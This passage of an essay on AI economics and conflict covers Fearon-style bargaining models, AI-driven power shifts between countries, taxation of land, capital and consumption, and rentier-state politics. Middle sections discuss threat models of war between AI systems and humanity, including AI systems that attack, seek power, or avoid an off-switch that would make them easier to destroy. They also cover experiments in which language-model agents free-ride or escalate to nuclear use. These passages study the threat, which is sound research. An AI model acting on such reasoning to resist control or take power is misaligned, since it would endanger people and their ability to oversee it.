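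The third obstacle is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one cannot be trusted to keep it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If side A wins 75 percent of the wars it starts and 50 percent of those side B starts, the advantage of striking first is 25 points. If the two sides together lose only 20 points by fighting, then under any peaceful split at least one of them would gain by attacking first.

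Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, but they had already lived in peace for some time with the same weapons. Sudden changes in strength seem to have mattered more.

### A power shift, worked through

In this invented example, A and B share a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. Either can start a war, which lowers each side's payoff by 1 and gives the winner the prize for all remaining periods. A's chance of winning is 50 percent in period one and 10 percent in every later period.

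If A fights at once, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If A waits, B can offer A at most the whole prize in period one. In the nine periods that remain, B expects 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 from fighting, so it will leave A at most 1.9.

| A's choice | Period one | Periods two to ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | | | 4 |
| Wait, and get the best terms B would accept | 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Wait, and get the worst terms A would accept | 1 | 0 | 1 |

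So A attacks, although splitting the prize evenly for ten periods would give each side 5 instead of 4. B would gladly promise that split, but it would have no reason to keep the promise in period two. Fearon stresses that A attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack by B.

The speed of the change matters more than its size. If A's chance of winning fell by the same 40 points in nine equal steps, A would still have a 46 percent chance in period two. Even on the worst terms, it would then get 3.1 from the later periods and 4.1 in total, slightly more than it would get by fighting.

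Suppose the original sudden shift still happens, but peace gives each side an extra 0.06 a period that war would destroy, for example from trade in skilled services. A receives this for ten periods. B also has more to lose from fighting in periods two to ten, so it would concede correspondingly more. A's best total from waiting becomes 2.9 + 19 × 0.06, or about 4.04, and A prefers peace. This requires B to make the full concession. If B offers as little as it can, the gains must be 0.3 a period, five times as large, for A to prefer peace.

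In this example, no one runs out of resources and the prize stays the same size. War occurs only because one side grows stronger too quickly. Rapid growth can therefore cause war even if the ideas prediction is right about resources. But an economy full of new ideas may also offer larger gains from peace, and an attacker can't capture gains that depend on the other side's cooperation.

A growing country can also reduce the danger by giving away some sources of its strength, such as chips or access to its best models. Fearon points out that this can be in the country's own interest if it prevents an attack while the country is still vulnerable. Higher war costs also reduce the danger. If war cost each side 4 instead of 1, A would gain nothing by attacking, whatever terms it expected later. Nuclear weapons raise the costs of war in this way, as long as AI doesn't make it possible to destroy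 or intercept them.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) explores how an extreme shift in power might occur without conquest, with the country leading in AI coming to produce over 99 percent of world output.

The argument depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and two economies that don't trade start at 60 and 40. By the time the larger one's output has become infinite, the smaller one's has only tripled, to 120. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40. Real output can't become infinite, but the larger economy's share could rise a long way before physical limits slowed its growth.

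Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a newsletter version of Davidson's article, puts the threshold at 50 percent of world output. A country that starts above it could refuse to trade and still pull ahead of everyone else combined. It would gain more by trading, but its technology would tend to spread to its partners. A country that starts below the threshold has no such advantage over the rest of the world.

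Forethought considers it quite plausible that the US could pass 50 percent of world output, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise would put the US at about 70 percent. This applies the eightfold rise to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3 and give the US a 73 percent share. The share itself can't rise eightfold because the US already produces about a quarter of world output. A single historical case shows that such a rise is possible but doesn't establish that it is likely. Britain also never came close to producing more than the rest of the world combined.

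Land is a further obstacle, because the US has only about 6 percent of the world's total. If land or sunlight limits output, the US would have to buy, rent or seize most of the land it needed abroad. It could also claim resources in space. Forethought asks whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim over 90 percent of the solar system's resources. If claims were instead proportional to economic size, space resources would help a country stay dominant but wouldn't make it dominant in the first place.

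A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong copy of the article, goes further and argues that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a lead of years, or perhaps months, in using AI to improve AI. This assumes that nobody attacks the country or imposes a very strong trade embargo on it. The comment also argues that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems had replaced the human researchers who might leak them.

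Those conditions assume away the bargaining problem. A rival that expects to have almost no influence in ten years is in A's position and has a strong reason to act while it still can. It may not have to guess the leader's intentions, because the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the Trump administration as preparing for American AI dominance and compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let industrial nations pull away from the rest.

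Forethought thinks the most likely route is for the US and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips so that they outgrow authoritarian countries. In the worked example's terms, such controls speed up the shift in power and shrink the gains from peace. Both changes make waiting less attractive to the country that is falling behind. The controls could still reduce the risk of war if they left that country too weak to attack, but China's nuclear weapons make that harder to achieve.

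### War between AI systems and humanity

The same model covers AI systems that act for themselves. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers systems that have goals conflicting with ours, can plan around what others will do, and together have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

Goldstein expects more disagreement about who would win a war between humans and AI than about who would win a war between countries. A model's test scores can't be converted into its chance of winning, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. People may also assume that software can never be a serious opponent, and so see no reason to negotiate.

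Power shifts are the other main danger. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may eventually improve themselves. Two obvious compromises would themselves shift power. Letting an AI system improve itself a little would make it harder to control, and accepting an off-switch would make the system easier to destroy.

A war between humans and AI systems might also be hard to limit. Countries at war often observe limits that both can recognise, such as sparing civilians or stopping at a river, because each has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems something comparable to lose, for example a territory such as Antarctica. Other proposals include better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how quickly those capabilities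 grow, and political rights for AI systems.

Some of these remedies conflict. Goldstein would make AI systems more like people so that the two sides understand each other, but would also build them in many different ways to make it hard for them to unite against us. If the resource prediction is right, granting AI systems territory would also give them the one asset whose income keeps rising. The analysis also treats AI systems as almost a single party. They might instead side with different countries or companies, and then bargaining between those countries or companies would be more urgent.

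### Contracts and property for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They start from a game in which humans and an AI system each choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If one attacks alone, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

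A legal right not to be switched off would not reliably change this, because it takes from people whatever it gives the AI system. Suppose a lone attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI system needs more than 1,000 to accept human control peacefully, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so they have no reason to choose that arrangement.

People and AIs can both benefit from trade. People might give an AI computing time in exchange for a vaccine design, with a court to enforce the deal. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 exchanges earn each side more than the 5,000 it would gain by attacking. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, but the prospect of further trade gives both sides a reason not to attack.

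This calculation counts distant gains as fully as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would just mean more exchanges were needed, but this holds only if the discount is very small. If the value of future gains falls by a fraction r per exchange, trade that goes on forever is worth about 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only when r is below 0.06 percent. At an annual interest rate of 5 percent, each year's trade would have to be worth at least 5 percent of the gain from a successful attack. Past trade doesn't count, since an attacker can usually keep what it has already earned.

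Trust matters as well, because attacking remains the best response to an attack. If future trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the other side's chance of attacking is below 83 percent. If trade is worth only 5,100, that chance has to be below 9 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate.

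*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft forum post, extends the model to cases in which humans and AI systems already depend on each other.

| Version of the game | Both attack | Humans attack alone | AI attacks alone | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 1,000 each | Humans get 5,000 | AI gets 5,000 | 3,000 each |
| Moderate ties | 500 each | Humans get 3,000 | AI gets 4,000 | 3,500 each |
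| Deep ties | 500 each | Humans get 2,000 | AI gets 3,000 | 4,000 each |

With moderate ties, humans would rather have peace, but the AI system still gains by attacking. Humans can foresee this, so both attack. Ties must be deep for both sides to prefer peace, and even then each must expect the other to keep it. The post's payoffs are illustrative, so they show that peace requires both sides to depend on the relationship, but not how close the ties would have to be in practice.

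### When people own land and their work is worth little

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to last because of *comparative advantage*. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost work. She pays an accountant $300 instead, although the accountant takes twice as long. An AI system that is better than people at everything might likewise hire them to maintain its servers, because its own computing time is too valuable to use for that work.

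Proponents of this argument for peace between AI systems and people acknowledge that it holds only if an AI system's scarcest input is something people use little of. People can live without AI chips, so a system short of chips might hire them. A system short of energy would do better to seize the power supply, since people need energy to survive. The argument therefore fails if the prediction of resource competition is right.

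As a rough illustration, suppose that in the fixed-land model people own all the land, AI systems own all the machines, and human workers supply 1 percent of everything except land. After the 100-fold growth with σ = 0.5, total output is 1,681 a year. Human work adds about 2.7 of that, and people receive nearly all of it as wages. AI systems therefore gain almost nothing by employing people, but pay them 1,412 a year in rent.

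An AI side that was certain to win a war could seize the land and stop paying rent. Even if the war destroyed a full year's output, the saved rent would make up for the loss in about 14 months. With σ = 2, rent is only 48 a year out of an output of 9,120, so making up for the same loss would take about 190 years. These figures are inferred from a simple model, but they suggest that peace would depend much more on how hard land is to replace than on how useful people remain as workers.

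Leasing land to AI systems benefits both sides, as selling them labour does. But conquered land stays as productive as before, whereas dead workers produce nothing, so an attacker can seize most of the gains from leasing. Selling the land would remove this incentive to attack, but people would then have only their labour to offer. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about resources in general, arguing that trade in them protects people only until the resources have changed hands.

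Salib and Goldstein have two replies. First, a very capable AI system might build fusion reactors and then be short of chips instead of energy. This applies the ideas prediction to war, and it depends on the inventions arriving before war becomes tempting. Second, people could make conquest less worthwhile, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if they lost a war. They could destroy the power lines and factories that make land valuable, though not the land itself.

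The rights could also make a later war worse by letting AI systems earn money and use it to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would punish violations heavily. They argue that rights that benefit both sides avoid the problem of shifting power. The ten-period example suggests otherwise, because gains from trade prevented war there only when they were large enough.

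### Unlimited and limited wants

How much an actor wants may affect bargaining as much as how strong it is. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Because there are infinitely many primes, it can always use more computers. For such an actor, an even chance of winning everything is as good as a guaranteed half. If a war between two such actors cost nothing and each had an even chance of winning, an equal split would be the only deal that neither would reject.

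Most people value a second house less than their first. Suppose that each side's satisfaction is the square root of its share of the prize. A war that each side has an even chance of winning, with the winner taking everything, then gives each an average satisfaction of 0.5, the same as a guaranteed quarter of the prize. Each side would therefore prefer any guaranteed share above a quarter to war, even if war destroyed nothing and used up no resources. In Fearon's model too, the more the two sides dislike risk, the more deals both prefer to war.

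An actor that is easily satisfied is easy to coexist with but also easy to exploit. Suppose that A's satisfaction rises in proportion to its share of a prize, up to 10 percent, and then stops rising. A 50 percent chance of winning the whole prize is worth no more to A than a guaranteed 5 percent of it, so a rival with unlimited wants could get 95 percent without fighting.

Growth makes peace easier only for actors with limited wants. If output rises 17-fold, an actor satisfied with an amount equal to 10 percent of today's output needs only 0.6 percent of the new total, which a rival can more easily give up. An actor that always wants more has as much reason to fight over the larger total as over the smaller one.

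Limited wants on the side that is growing stronger can also solve the commitment problem. Once B is satisfied, it gains nothing by taking A's last few percent, so A can safely wait. But A has to know that B will be satisfied, and B would say so whether or not it was true. Even an actor with modest final goals may seek more power to protect what it has, and Goldstein expects AI systems in general to do this. A government whose citizens are already comfortable might likewise keep building robots because its neighbour does.

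### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they share a scarce resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model fish the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. The agents can keep fishing forever if each catches 10 tonnes a month, but if each tries to catch 12, the lake is empty in the third month.

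Most of the 15 models tested destroyed the resource, and the best kept it going for a full year in only about 54 percent of runs. Agents overfished more when they couldn't talk to one another, and did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The results are poor evidence about current models, because the models tested were from 2024 and far weaker than today's, and some of the failures came from not working out the effects of their own catch.

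Better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring more cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado tested models in a four-player public-goods game. Each player starts with 100 points and can keep them or put them in a shared pool, which is doubled and divided equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, but if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed only 20 percent of the time.

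*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a repeated game where agents could choose to join a group that punished free-riders. Several ordinary models sustained high levels of cooperation, but reasoning models such as o1 often did not.

Keeping the points is the best move for a player who cares only about its own score and will never meet the others again. The reasoning models may have analysed the game better, or taken the score as their goal. Either way, their behaviour is closer than GPT-4o's generosity to that of the self-interested parties in Fearon's model. But the points have no value outside the game, and a few words in the instructions can change the goal a model pursues. A real AI system acting for a company would also have contracts, a reputation and an owner, which the game leaves out.

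In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games, and no model ever surrendered. GPT-5.2 escalated much more readily when the game had a deadline, as one would expect if the prospect of future dealings restrains players. But the games had no real consequences, and the models may have been imitating how novels and strategy books describe such crises. The simulations also leave out the reasons a government advised by an AI system would itself have to avoid nuclear war.

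## Who receives the income and what can be taxed

Most people live on wages, and most governments rely heavily on wage taxes. Pay and benefits made up 58 percent of US gross domestic income in 1980 and 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The Tax Foundation, a think tank, puts the share at 50.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Labour's share fell by 6.6 points in 45 years and then by another point in three quarters. Statisticians revise these figures, so the size of the latest drop may change.

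The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' separate series on labor's share of income fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Popular Information reports that this is the lowest level since the series began in 1947. According to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), workers' bargaining position has worsened since the pandemic, when employers were struggling to hire. AI is therefore only one possible cause, and most of the decline happened before AI could have mattered.

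Corporate profits rose from 6 to nearly 12 percent of income between 1980 and late 2025, about as much as labour's share fell. But the Tax Foundation warns against counting everything except pay as capital income. Another think tank, ITIF, points to housing. Rental income, including imputed rent, rose 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68 percent. Profits also combine returns on machines with income from patents and temporary shortages, so we can't tell from these totals which owners gained most.

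### Land, machines or ideas

If labour's share of income keeps falling, the income it loses could go to the owners of land, machines or protected ideas. Landowners gain most in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, where investors can add machine workers but not land. Owners of computers gain most in Restrepo's model, where the supply of computing power grows without limit. Owners of ideas gain when patents or secrecy keep competitors out, as Romer describes.

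Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the owners of machines with the owners of AI software. Production in their model needs hardware, meaning physical capital such as chips and robots, and instructions, which people or software can supply. Hardware and instructions are poor substitutes for each other. Once AI can supply every essential instruction, copies of the software can quickly fill all the available hardware, and hardware becomes the bottleneck. Hardware's share of income then approaches 100 percent, while the shares of software and human work approach zero.

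The earlier formula for land's share shows how this happens. Suppose hardware starts with 40 percent of income, σ is 0.5, and the supply of instructions grows 100-fold relative to hardware. Hardware's share becomes 0.4/(0.6/100 + 0.4), or about 98.5 percent.

Growiec and colleagues expect software's share of income to rise for a while, so AI companies could earn a great deal before income shifts to hardware owners. They also assume that each input earns roughly what it adds to output. A company with the only good AI model could charge more than that and keep its income for longer.

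Their model leaves out land. Factories can make more robots but not more land, so hardware owners could later lose income to landowners for the same reason that software owners lost income to hardware owners. If so, the three predictions could describe successive stages of one economy.

### Why wealth might concentrate

Trammell wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025. They were responding to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

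Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They argue that extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so when rich people accumulated capital, they lowered the return on it and raised wages. Most studies support this view. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US.

After full automation, robots can produce without workers. Adding more robots therefore need not lower the return on capital, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. The distribution of income then depends far more on who owns the capital than it does now.

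Ownership is already very unequal. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which can't be used to build robots or run data centres. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for shares in public companies at well over 0.9.

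Inequality could then keep growing, because some people save more or find better investments. If one fortune grows by 10 percent a year and another by 8 percent, the ratio between them grows about sixfold in a century. Small investors also can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 percent since 2000. Today a poor person can catch up by earning a good wage, and a poor country by giving its workers better equipment, but neither route works once labour adds little to output.

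Trammell and Patel therefore favour a tax on capital that takes a larger fraction from larger fortunes. They would tax big inheritances especially heavily. People seem to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, so taxing inheritances would reduce saving by less.

The tax would have to be global because owners can build their next factory abroad, even if few would move an existing one. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. At a 100 percent return, this takes about seven months. Capital shifts even faster when machines wear out quickly, and AI chips lose about 30 percent of their value a year. Automated factories also don't need a skilled local workforce, and some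 could operate in international waters or in space.

A capital tax would also reduce growth more than it does today, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. If machines return 20 percent a year and their owners reinvest everything, the economy grows by 20 percent a year. A 25 percent tax on that return cuts growth to 15 percent if the revenue is spent on consumption. After 30 years, the economy is 66 times its original size with the tax and 237 times without it.

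### Who bears a tax on machines

Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that workers might end up paying the tax. Savers invest only if they expect a high enough return after tax. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they invest in fewer machines until the remaining ones earn enough to cover the tax. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce less and earn lower wages.

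In an invented example, capital earns a third of income, σ between capital and labour is 1, machines don't wear out, and savers require a 5 percent return after tax. If capital income is taxed at 50 percent, machines must earn 10 percent before tax. Investors cut back until there is half as much capital per unit of output, and total output falls from 100 to about 71. Wages fall from 67 to 47. The tax raises about 12, so even if workers receive all of it, they end up with 59, less than the original 67.

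Albrecht adds that workers lose more when machines can easily replace people, because employers then cut back more on machines when they become more expensive. A global tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of saving it.

This is a strong argument against heavy capital taxes while wages still matter. It is much weaker after full automation, when people without capital have almost no wages to lose. They gain from the transfers, at least at first, though slower growth will eventually make them smaller than they could have been. Albrecht and the two essayists are largely writing about different periods.

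Albrecht also doubts that labour's share will ever reach zero. Accumulating capital could bring it there only if investors always found it worthwhile to add more machines. If machines lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers want 3 percent on top, each new machine must return at least 33 percent a year, no matter how many already exist. A shortage of land could push the return below that level, and capital's share might then stop at 70 or 80 percent. But machines become obsolete because better ones arrive, and better machines also make it cheaper to add capacity. Obsolescence alone therefore need not stop growth.

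### Taxing land rent

A tax on land avoids both of the problems with a tax on machines. Suppose a field is worth $1,000 a year to a farmer, and the landlord charges that much. If the government takes $900 of the rent, the landlord still keeps $100, which is better than leaving the field empty. The landlord can't add the tax to the rent, because the farmer is already paying everything the field is worth. The tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, and nobody can move land to another country.

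The revenue such a tax could raise depends on σ. In the earlier fixed-land example, a full tax on land rent raises 5 percent of income at the start. After all other inputs grow 100-fold, it raises 84 percent with σ = 0.5, still 5 percent with σ = 1, and 0.5 percent with σ = 2.

A resource tax can't take more than the whole rent, because nobody would then want to own the land. If resources receive 84 percent of income, the tax could fund almost any amount of redistribution, but if they receive 5 percent, it would leave the other 95 percent with the owners of everything else. This is why Trammell and Patel think resource taxes can't contain inequality. They expect the resource share to approach 100 percent only near physical limits.

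A small share of a huge economy can still be a lot of money. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts US tax revenue at about 25 percent of GDP, or 25 in the example, where total income starts at 100. Even with σ = 2, a full land tax eventually raises 48, nearly twice as much. Land taxes could therefore keep people out of poverty in a very rich economy while barely narrowing the gap between them and the owners of machines. In the early years of automation, however, they would raise little more than the original 5.

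The tax office has to separate land from what people have built on it. Say a bare field rents for $200 a year and an irrigated one for $300, and irrigation costs $80 a year. The owner gains $20 a year by installing it. A 50 percent tax on the whole rent leaves the owner only $50 of the extra $100, which doesn't cover the $80 cost. A tax on the $200 alone would not discourage irrigation, but an assessor has to estimate what the field would rent for without it.

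Location makes this harder. Trammell and Patel point out that a typical US house costs as much as more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. Rent that comes from being near other people is a good tax base as long as those people don't move away, but a robot factory has less reason to pay for land in a city.

A full tax would also reduce the sale price of land to almost nothing, since buyers pay for the rent they expect to keep. A family that had just borrowed to buy a plot would lose as much as one that had inherited a similar plot. Governments could phase the tax in or compensate recent buyers, but either would reduce revenue at first.

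Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing other fixed factors too, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can recreate. They warn against taxing things that only look fixed. Known deposits of rare earths are limited today, but companies will search for more if they expect to profit. Similarly, a very heavy tax on chip makers' profits could discourage them from building the factories that would end the memory shortage of 2026.

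### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax as wages lose importance. A tax on wages can't raise much once wages are a small part of income. In their model, the most it can raise, as a share of output, is

h / (1 + ε·h),

where h is labour's share of income and ε measures how much people cut their working hours when their pay after tax falls. With ε at 0.5, a government can raise up to 50 percent of output when labour's share is two-thirds, but less than 10 percent when it is a tenth.

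A constant consumption tax reaches income from land and machines without discouraging saving. Suppose a person can spend $100 now or invest it and have $200 later. With a 25 percent tax on purchases, the money buys $80 worth of goods now or $160 worth later, so waiting still doubles what the person gets. A 50 percent tax on investment income would leave only $150 later, so the person would have less reason to wait.

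Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a flat consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all current US taxes. If the government pays the revenue out equally to everyone, people who spend little receive more than they pay. In a model without labour, an extremely high rate could make everyone's consumption almost equal at no economic cost. Real consumers would evade such a tax or make more things at home, so Korinek and Lockwood see some role for capital taxes when consumption taxes reach their practical limit.

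In notes they added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a consumption tax could limit inequality in what people can spend. They object that it leaves a few people with ownership of the machines and the power that comes with it. A billionaire who reinvests everything pays almost nothing until they spend the money.

Growiec and colleagues prefer to give people capital directly. Under *universal basic capital*, everyone receives shares that they can't sell, and their income grows with the stock of machines. Growiec and colleagues find that a capital tax that funds a basic income reduces income inequality similarly but leaves ownership concentrated. They expect owners to resist the tax and lobby for smaller payments. Shares also have a practical advantage if governments acquire them before an AI boom raises their price.

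The two papers differ on taxing the tokens that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood think such a tax could work well if only consumers pay it. Growiec and colleagues expect it to become irrelevant as software's share of income falls. Both can be right, since a token tax might raise useful revenue for some years before hardware becomes the bottleneck.

### Compensating losers and shortening patents

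Korinek and Stiglitz defend redistribution partly as a substitute for missing insurance. If people could have bought insurance against automation before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, many would have, and the winners would now be paying the losers. Nobody could buy such a policy, because insurers can't write a contract about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Taxes and transfers can provide some of the compensation that this insurance would have provided.

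Everyone can gain from automation if redistribution loses little output, because the winners can then compensate the losers and still gain themselves. If redistribution loses a lot of output, workers may be worse off whatever the government does, and Korinek and Stiglitz consider it rational for them to oppose the technology. Compensation is comparatively easy when land limits growth, because landowners receive the gains and a tax on land rent wastes little output.

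Governments can also change how long inventors can profit from a patent. Suppose an invention saves manufacturers the same amount every year forever, and the patent holder can charge them the full saving. At 5 percent interest, a 20-year patent gives the holder about 62 percent of the invention's total value, and a ten-year patent gives about 39 percent. Users receive the rest through lower costs. If the research costs half of the total value, it would lose money under the ten-year patent, so the invention doesn't happen. If it costs a fifth, the invention still happens and users get more of the benefit.

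In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, shorter patents also help workers by reducing the reward for inventing machines that replace them. Governments could instead keep patents long, accept more of these machines and compensate workers with revenue from a capital tax. This works only if the tax doesn't reduce investment much. Albrecht expects it to reduce investment a lot, in which case patent reform or a land tax would be safer for workers.

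Patent reform does little about AI companies that keep their models secret, or about firms that stay dominant after a patent expires because everyone already uses their product. For these cases, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest taxes on monopoly profits and stronger competition policy. They also favour more public research, whose results a government can give away. But if land is scarce and hard to replace, cheaper inventions may mostly raise rents, as Henry George expected.

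### The best beach and human work

People want some things mainly because few others can have them. Economists call these *positional goods*. Trammell and Patel's example is the world's most beautiful beach, which the very rich might bid for in an automated economy. Robots could build thousands of pleasant beaches, but only one beach can be the most beautiful.

If everyone's income rises 100-fold and people keep spending a tenth of it on positional goods, the prices of those goods also rise about 100-fold, and the same people probably end up with them. The owners of these goods still receive a tenth of all income, while the other nine-tenths buys far more than before. So the prediction that ideas will bring abundance can be right about food, medicine and energy even if the best beaches remain as scarce as they are now.

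Scarcity of positional goods, such as famous beaches, is less of a worry for living standards than scarcity of farmland, which can leave people hungry. Positional goods are also good to tax, since taxing a famous beach doesn't make it disappear. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested taxing desirable home locations to help pay for redistribution.

Human work might become a positional good too. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, argues that people will keep paying for things because a human made them. Thompson expects cheap AI art to make human art more valuable, and doubts that anyone will impress a partner with goods mass-produced by robots. He also notes that farming employed 81 percent of American workers in 1810 and about 1 percent two centuries later, as people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined.

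The farming comparison is weak evidence about full automation, because machines at that time could not do the new jobs. The preference for human work is a better argument. If people spend a constant tenth of their income on human services, workers together receive about a tenth of all income, and their pay rises with the economy. But most of that money might go to a few famous performers. Thompson's evidence that people prefer human content includes the low ranking of OpenAI's video app Sora, but that ranking is a poor guide to what people will want from much better systems.

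Thompson also asks why ownership should matter if robots can give everyone everything they want. It would still matter because robots can't make more of some things, such as land. Someone with no income can't outbid a solar farm developer for land, however cheap robot labour is.

### Machines that own machines

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds the premises implausible. Those premises are that people survive, own most of the capital and make the important decisions, and that the law protects holdings of any size indefinitely. If AI systems can own property and invest better than people do, the process that concentrates wealth among the best investors would concentrate it among AI systems. Thompson also doubts that today's property law would survive such a change.

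Mowshowitz is less worried about inequality as such. He thinks that if people stay in control of a vastly richer economy, a very small tax could give everyone a comfortable life, and he sees little harm in someone else owning a galaxy. Patel objects to one person owning that much, even if everyone else is rich. Mowshowitz is more worried that great wealth buys political power. He supports resource taxes on Earth as a source of revenue, but thinks a wealth tax in California today would drive technology companies away.

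Consumption taxes would not reach an AI system that owns capital and reinvests its income, because it buys no consumer goods. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which an AI system owns all capital and people live entirely on what the government collects from it. They compare taxing this capital to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax takes about 4 percent of the AI system's capital each year, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future.

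The rate rises to about 11 percent in an example where capital grows quickly and people are less willing to postpone consumption. Either rate would support people generously in a fast-growing economy if the AI system paid it. Korinek and Lockwood assume that it would, but Mowshowitz doubts that a government could force it to pay.

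## Whether citizens keep influence over distribution

A tax on land or machines helps people only if their government collects it and shares the money. Most people can now influence that decision through their votes and through their work, which produces income and tax revenue that a government would lose by treating them badly. Full automation would remove most of the influence that comes from work, and might make it easier for a government to stop holding real elections.

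### Governments that don't need taxpayers

A *rentier state* is a country whose government gets most of its income from rents, usually from oil, rather than from taxing its people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, gives several reasons why such governments might be less democratic. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how the state spends its money. The ruler can also buy support with public jobs and pay for more police and soldiers. And because oil production employs few people, a country can get rich from it without the education and specialised work that help people organise. Ross also cites John Waterbury, who doubted the point about taxes because he saw little evidence that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to pressure for democracy, although it had led to revolts.

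*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. As an invented example of the incentive it describes, suppose a government taxes wages at 30 percent and spends $100,000 on an education that raises a person's lifetime earnings by $500,000. The government gets back $150,000. If automation cuts the gain in earnings to $50,000, the government gets back only $15,000 and loses money on every pupil.

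Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken these incentives more than oil does, because oil states still need people to run ministries and armies, and because oil can run out. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. But voters can demand schools even when schools don't pay for themselves, so the argument is most worrying where rulers don't face elections.

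Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argued in 2021 that automation could also undo the conditions that helped democracy spread. His argument, which Trammell and Patel discuss, builds on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In this theory, elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters and much to fear from a revolt. Landowners feared voters because a new government could easily divide up their estates. Factory owners had less to fear, since breaking up a factory ruins it, and they benefited from educated workers. Those workers could also strike, and armies needed them as soldiers.

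Once machines do the work and the fighting, striking or refusing military service will give people less leverage. People who live on state payments may also vote for heavier redistribution. If the resource prediction is right, many of the richest people would again be landowners, with the same reasons to resist democracy that landowners had in the past.

Garfinkel thought a major decline in democracy was more likely than not in the long run, partly because dictatorship has been the norm for most of the past 5,000 years. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) likewise attributes modern democracy to unusual conditions that may not last. But Garfinkel acknowledged that theories about why democracy spread are hard to confirm.

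### Redistribution and the power to disrupt

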